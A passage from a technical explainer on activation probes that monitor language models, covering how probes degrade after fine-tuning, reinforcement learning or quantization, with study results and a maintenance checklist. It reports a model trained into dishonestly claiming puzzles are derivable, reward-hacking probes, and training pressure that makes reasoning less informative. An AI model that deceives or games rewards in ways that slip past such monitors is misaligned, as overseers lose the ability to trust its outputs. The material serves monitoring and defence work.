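This penalty acted on text, so the figures don't show what would happen with a probe. But a probe that reads reasoning tokens and feeds into the reward also puts pressure on the reasoning, even if its builder only wants to change the answer. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and it gives this run as one example of why. A developer who follows the same policy would have to leave reasoning tokens out of any probe score used in training and keep those readings for monitoring. Even that may not fully protect the reasoning.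 Wong and colleagues cite evidence that penalties based only on a model's output can also make its reasoning less informative.

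## Checking the monitor after the model changes

A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model. When a developer fine-tunes that model, trains it with reinforcement learning or stores its weights at lower precision, the activations change but the probe stays the same. The probe still returns a score between 0 and 1 for every token, so the developer won't notice any loss of accuracy without testing for it.

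### Shifted scores, moved directions and lost information

In the mildest case, an update adds roughly the same vector $c$ to every activation. The probe's raw score becomes

$$w \cdot (h + c) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot c$$

All scores move by the same amount, so harmful traces still rank above harmless ones and the AUROC doesn't change. Only the alarm threshold is wrong, and setting a new one fixes the problem.

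An update can also rotate the activations, turning $h$ into $Rh$. The old probe then computes

$$w \cdot (Rh) = (R^{\top} w) \cdot h$$

which is the same as reading the original activations along a different direction. The ranking itself gets worse, and no threshold can repair it. But the information is still there, and a probe with weights $Rw$ would reproduce the old scores exactly.

The worst case is that the activations at that layer no longer distinguish harmful traces from harmless ones, so no probe there can work.

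Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tell such cases apart by trying monitors in a fixed order: the old probe, a refitted linear probe, a refitted nonlinear probe, a probe at another layer, and finally a separate model that reads the input or output. In one test, a vision model classified birds photographed against land or water. After concept erasure at layer 9, the AUROC for detecting the background was 44% with the old direction and 59% with a refitted linear probe, but above 98% with a nonlinear probe. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. A failed linear refit doesn't prove that the information is gone. In some other runs the nonlinear probe also failed, which suggests real erasure.

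### Fine-tuning does more damage than quantization

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then scored the unchanged probes after twelve kinds of update. These included quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits; LoRA, which fine-tunes the model through a small adapter; and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. The table covers 2,520 combinations of model, monitored property, update, layer and training sample.

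| Update | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 5 points or more | Ended below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | −0.2 to −0.6 points | 0.8 to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −3.7 points | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −3.8 points | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −5.7 points | 54% | 14% |

How often the probes got worse also depended on what they monitored. Scores for probes that detect personal information fell by at least 5 points in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound alarming. Some of the fine-tuning had changed how the models handle personal information, which may explain part of the difference.

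AUROC can understate how much a monitor's detection rate drops when the model changes. For probes that detect high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by only 1.4 points, but the share of cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 points. In a smaller check of 12 cases, probes applied to the model's response lost 8.2 points of AUROC, while those applied to the prompt lost 3.0. Probes applied to reasoning may also be more affected than those applied to prompts, because the model generates its reasoning too.

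Most of the damage came from moved directions. In 42 cases that Duan examined, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A cheaper repair needs no labels. The developer runs the old and new models on the same prompts, fits a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations $h'$ back to the old ones, and keeps the old probe:

$$s = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot (A h') + b)$$

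This repaired all 111 stale cases in a set of 216. A case counted as repaired if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC, but the typical result was much better. Probes for personal information had lost 13 to 15 points and returned to between 85% and 86%, about where they started. For a model with a width of 8,192, a full matrix would have 67 million entries, so the developer would need many prompts or a simpler map.

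*ProbeX*, an open-source project that tests probes on live serving engines, also found that common 8-bit and 4-bit quantization formats did not harm its probes, but crude rounding to 4 bits lowered a privacy probe's AUROC by 23 points at one layer. The project detects such failures by rerunning old labelled examples through the quantized model and comparing the probe's direction with a difference of means computed from the new activations. This check identified every broken probe in 53 test cases without a false alarm, but the idea for the check came from those same cases.

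### The toxicity experiment

Refitting a probe to the changed model can fail even when the model's activations still contain the information. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in two ways. In preference training, a text classifier or a set of probes picked the least and most toxic of five responses, and the model learned to prefer the less toxic one. In supervised training, the model trained on toxic comments, with or without a probe's score added to the loss. Before training, 22 to 23% of the model's responses were toxic.

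| Training | Toxic responses | Original probes | Probes kept out of training | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | – | 86.6% | 77.0% |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 97.7% | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 97.4% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Toxic comments, one-probe penalty | 35% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 97.3% |
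| Toxic comments, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 95.7% |

The last three columns give AUROC after training. Retraining clearly beat the original probe in only one run, the one with a one-probe penalty. In most of the other runs, the original probes had lost little that retraining could restore. These results support a narrower claim than Wehner and Fritz's conclusion that retraining consistently recovers high accuracy.

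The first row is the exception, because the retrained probes did worse than probes that had never seen the updated model. The information therefore can't have been missing from the activations. A shortage of toxic examples might explain the worse result. If only 11% of responses are toxic, a training set of 500 contains about 55 toxic ones. The results come from a single training run per setting, and the researchers call them noisy.

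They also suggest that the penalty lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless responses without changing their order, so a lower threshold restored much of the lost accuracy.

### Reinforcement learning and the bluffing study

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a public version trained with GRPO. Nabi fitted probes separately to each model to distinguish reasoning questions from factual ones. The two models' probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.445, or an angle of about 64 degrees, but the best refitted probe still had an AUROC of 100%.

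This is weaker evidence of rotation than it looks, because ten probes that Wehner and Fritz trained on different samples from one dataset, all for the same unchanged model, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. Nabi's difference-of-means directions, which should depend less on the details of fitting, moved by a similar amount, so some of the rotation is probably real. But Nabi did not run the old probe on the new model, so we don't know whether it would have failed. The task was also very easy, since a classifier that counted words reached 99.1%.

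Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested an old probe on a model changed by further training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles that asked whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They rewarded the model for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof, and in ten runs it ended up giving that answer to almost every puzzle. Before this training, a linear probe fitted to activations at the last token of the prompt had been 99% accurate at telling whether the statement was derivable.

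After the model's honesty collapsed, the old probe still usually scored derivable statements above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 92 to 99%, but its cutoff of zero no longer separated them. Underivable statements, which should have scored below zero, now averaged between +2 and +13, while derivable ones averaged between +22 and +27. As a result, the probe misclassified 55 to 98% of the underivable statements as derivable. Refitted probes were 97.5 to 98.8% accurate.

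The model's activations therefore still contained the correct answer when its output did not. If the probe had kept its old cutoff, its output would have matched most of the model's false claims, which is a worrying direction of error for a monitor. The probe was not part of the reward, and it read a single token before the model had written anything, so the result may not apply to long reasoning. On harder puzzles, where the probe had been 90% accurate before training, its AUROC after a collapse was 90 to 95%.

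Fel and colleagues found that when the probe's score was used in training, the original probe stayed largely reliable as long as no gradient passed through the score. Letting gradients through badly damaged a reward-hacking probe, though refitting a linear probe restored detection. Wong and colleagues' probes could lose reliability even without such gradients, so a developer should test the probe in either case.

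Refitting also doesn't work for every kind of probe. According to Bottman and Oblomkov's summary, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, a refitted probe for the task's own domain could still distinguish hacked code from honest code, while refitted probes for deception in general did much worse.

### New inputs, new models and missing readings

A probe can also fail on an unchanged model when the inputs change, as probes trained on XSTest did on OR-Bench. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes to predict from the first 128 tokens of a mathematical solution whether it would be correct. The AUROC was 77.9% on problems from the collection used for training but 63.0% on GSM8K's school mathematics. Refitting the probe would help only if it used labelled examples of the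 new kind of problem.

Moving a probe to a different model is harder still. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have activations of the same size, but an ordinary probe trained on one performed at chance on the other. Bakker and Louizos describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred reference examples, which any model can process. Probes for mathematical correctness built this way averaged 78.0% on models they had not been trained on. They scored only 52.4% on GPT-OSS, although a probe trained on that model scored 78.5%. These portable probes also held up better than ordinary ones after fine-tuning, but a developer would still have to test them on each new model.

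Prefix caching can also leave readings missing. *ProbeX* found that monitors that read tokens inside the prompt lost 94.4% of their coverage on requests with shared beginnings. Probes on the prompt's last token were unaffected, because the engine recomputes that token even when the prompt is cached. Forcing the engine to recompute everything cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2. Missing readings can be mistaken for a stale probe, so before refitting anything, a developer should check that the number of scored tokens matches the number in the text.

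### A maintenance procedure

The following checks should run after every fine-tuning or reinforcement learning update. After quantization, a smaller spot check is probably enough.

1. Keep a fixed test set of labelled traces that no probe has trained on. Run the same saved text through the old and new models, so that any change in the scores comes from the model and not from new wording.
2. Score the set with the old probe and with one refitted on separate examples. Record the AUROC and the share of harmful traces caught at the threshold in use.
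3. Label some new traces written by the updated model. It may reason differently or refuse more often, so old labels about its answers may no longer apply.
4. Keep at least one probe out of all training, preferably one with different training data and a different layer. If it still works after the training probe has failed, the training has probably affected that particular probe more than the property itself.
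5. Have a text monitor read a random sample of new traces, including ones the probe did not flag, and review the disagreements.
6. Track the share of traffic that the probe flags, and score the same sample of requests with the old and new versions.

If a probe normally flags 5% of traces, the flagged share in a sample of 10,000 independent traces has a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. A fall to 4% is therefore a real change, but the cause could be better behaviour, different users, missing readings or an outdated probe. In the bluffing study, keeping the old cutoff would have made the problem seem to disappear.

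The developer should choose the criteria for retraining before seeing the results. Duan's criteria were a fall of 5 points in AUROC or a final AUROC below 70%. The 70% criterion is too lenient for most alarms, and a limit on the loss of recall at the working threshold would be more useful. With 200 harmful traces, a measured recall of 80% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a fall of 10 points would usually be noticeable.

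### A worked example

Suppose a company fine-tunes its model and runs these checks. The old probe's AUROC falls from 95% to 70%, and a refitted linear probe reaches 94% (all figures are invented).

The probe ranked a harmful trace below a harmless one in 5% of pairs before the update, compared with 30% now. A new threshold can't fix this because it doesn't change the ranking. The refitted probe recovers 24 of the 25 lost percentage points, so the new model still represents the information linearly, but along a different direction. The company should switch to the refitted probe and set its threshold on harmless traces from the new model. It should also rescore the saved text of every trace handled since the update, since the old probe will have missed many harmful ones.

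The 94% shows that the probe can again tell harmful traces from harmless ones, not that the model is as safe as before. The refitted probe may also rely on different evidence from the old one, so the company should repeat the comparison with a classifier that reads only the text.

Other results would point to other repairs. These figures are invented too:

| Old probe | Refitted linear probe | Refitted nonlinear probe | Likely cause | Repair |
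|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94%, but catches far fewer cases at the old threshold | 95% | 95% | Scores have shifted | Set a new threshold |
| 70% | 94% | 94% | Direction has moved | Realign the activations or refit |
| 70% | 72% | 93% | Information is no longer in linear form | Use a nonlinear probe or another layer |
| 70% | 72% | 73% | Information is missing at this layer, or the refit had too few examples | Collect more labels, try other layers and rely on the text monitor meanwhile |
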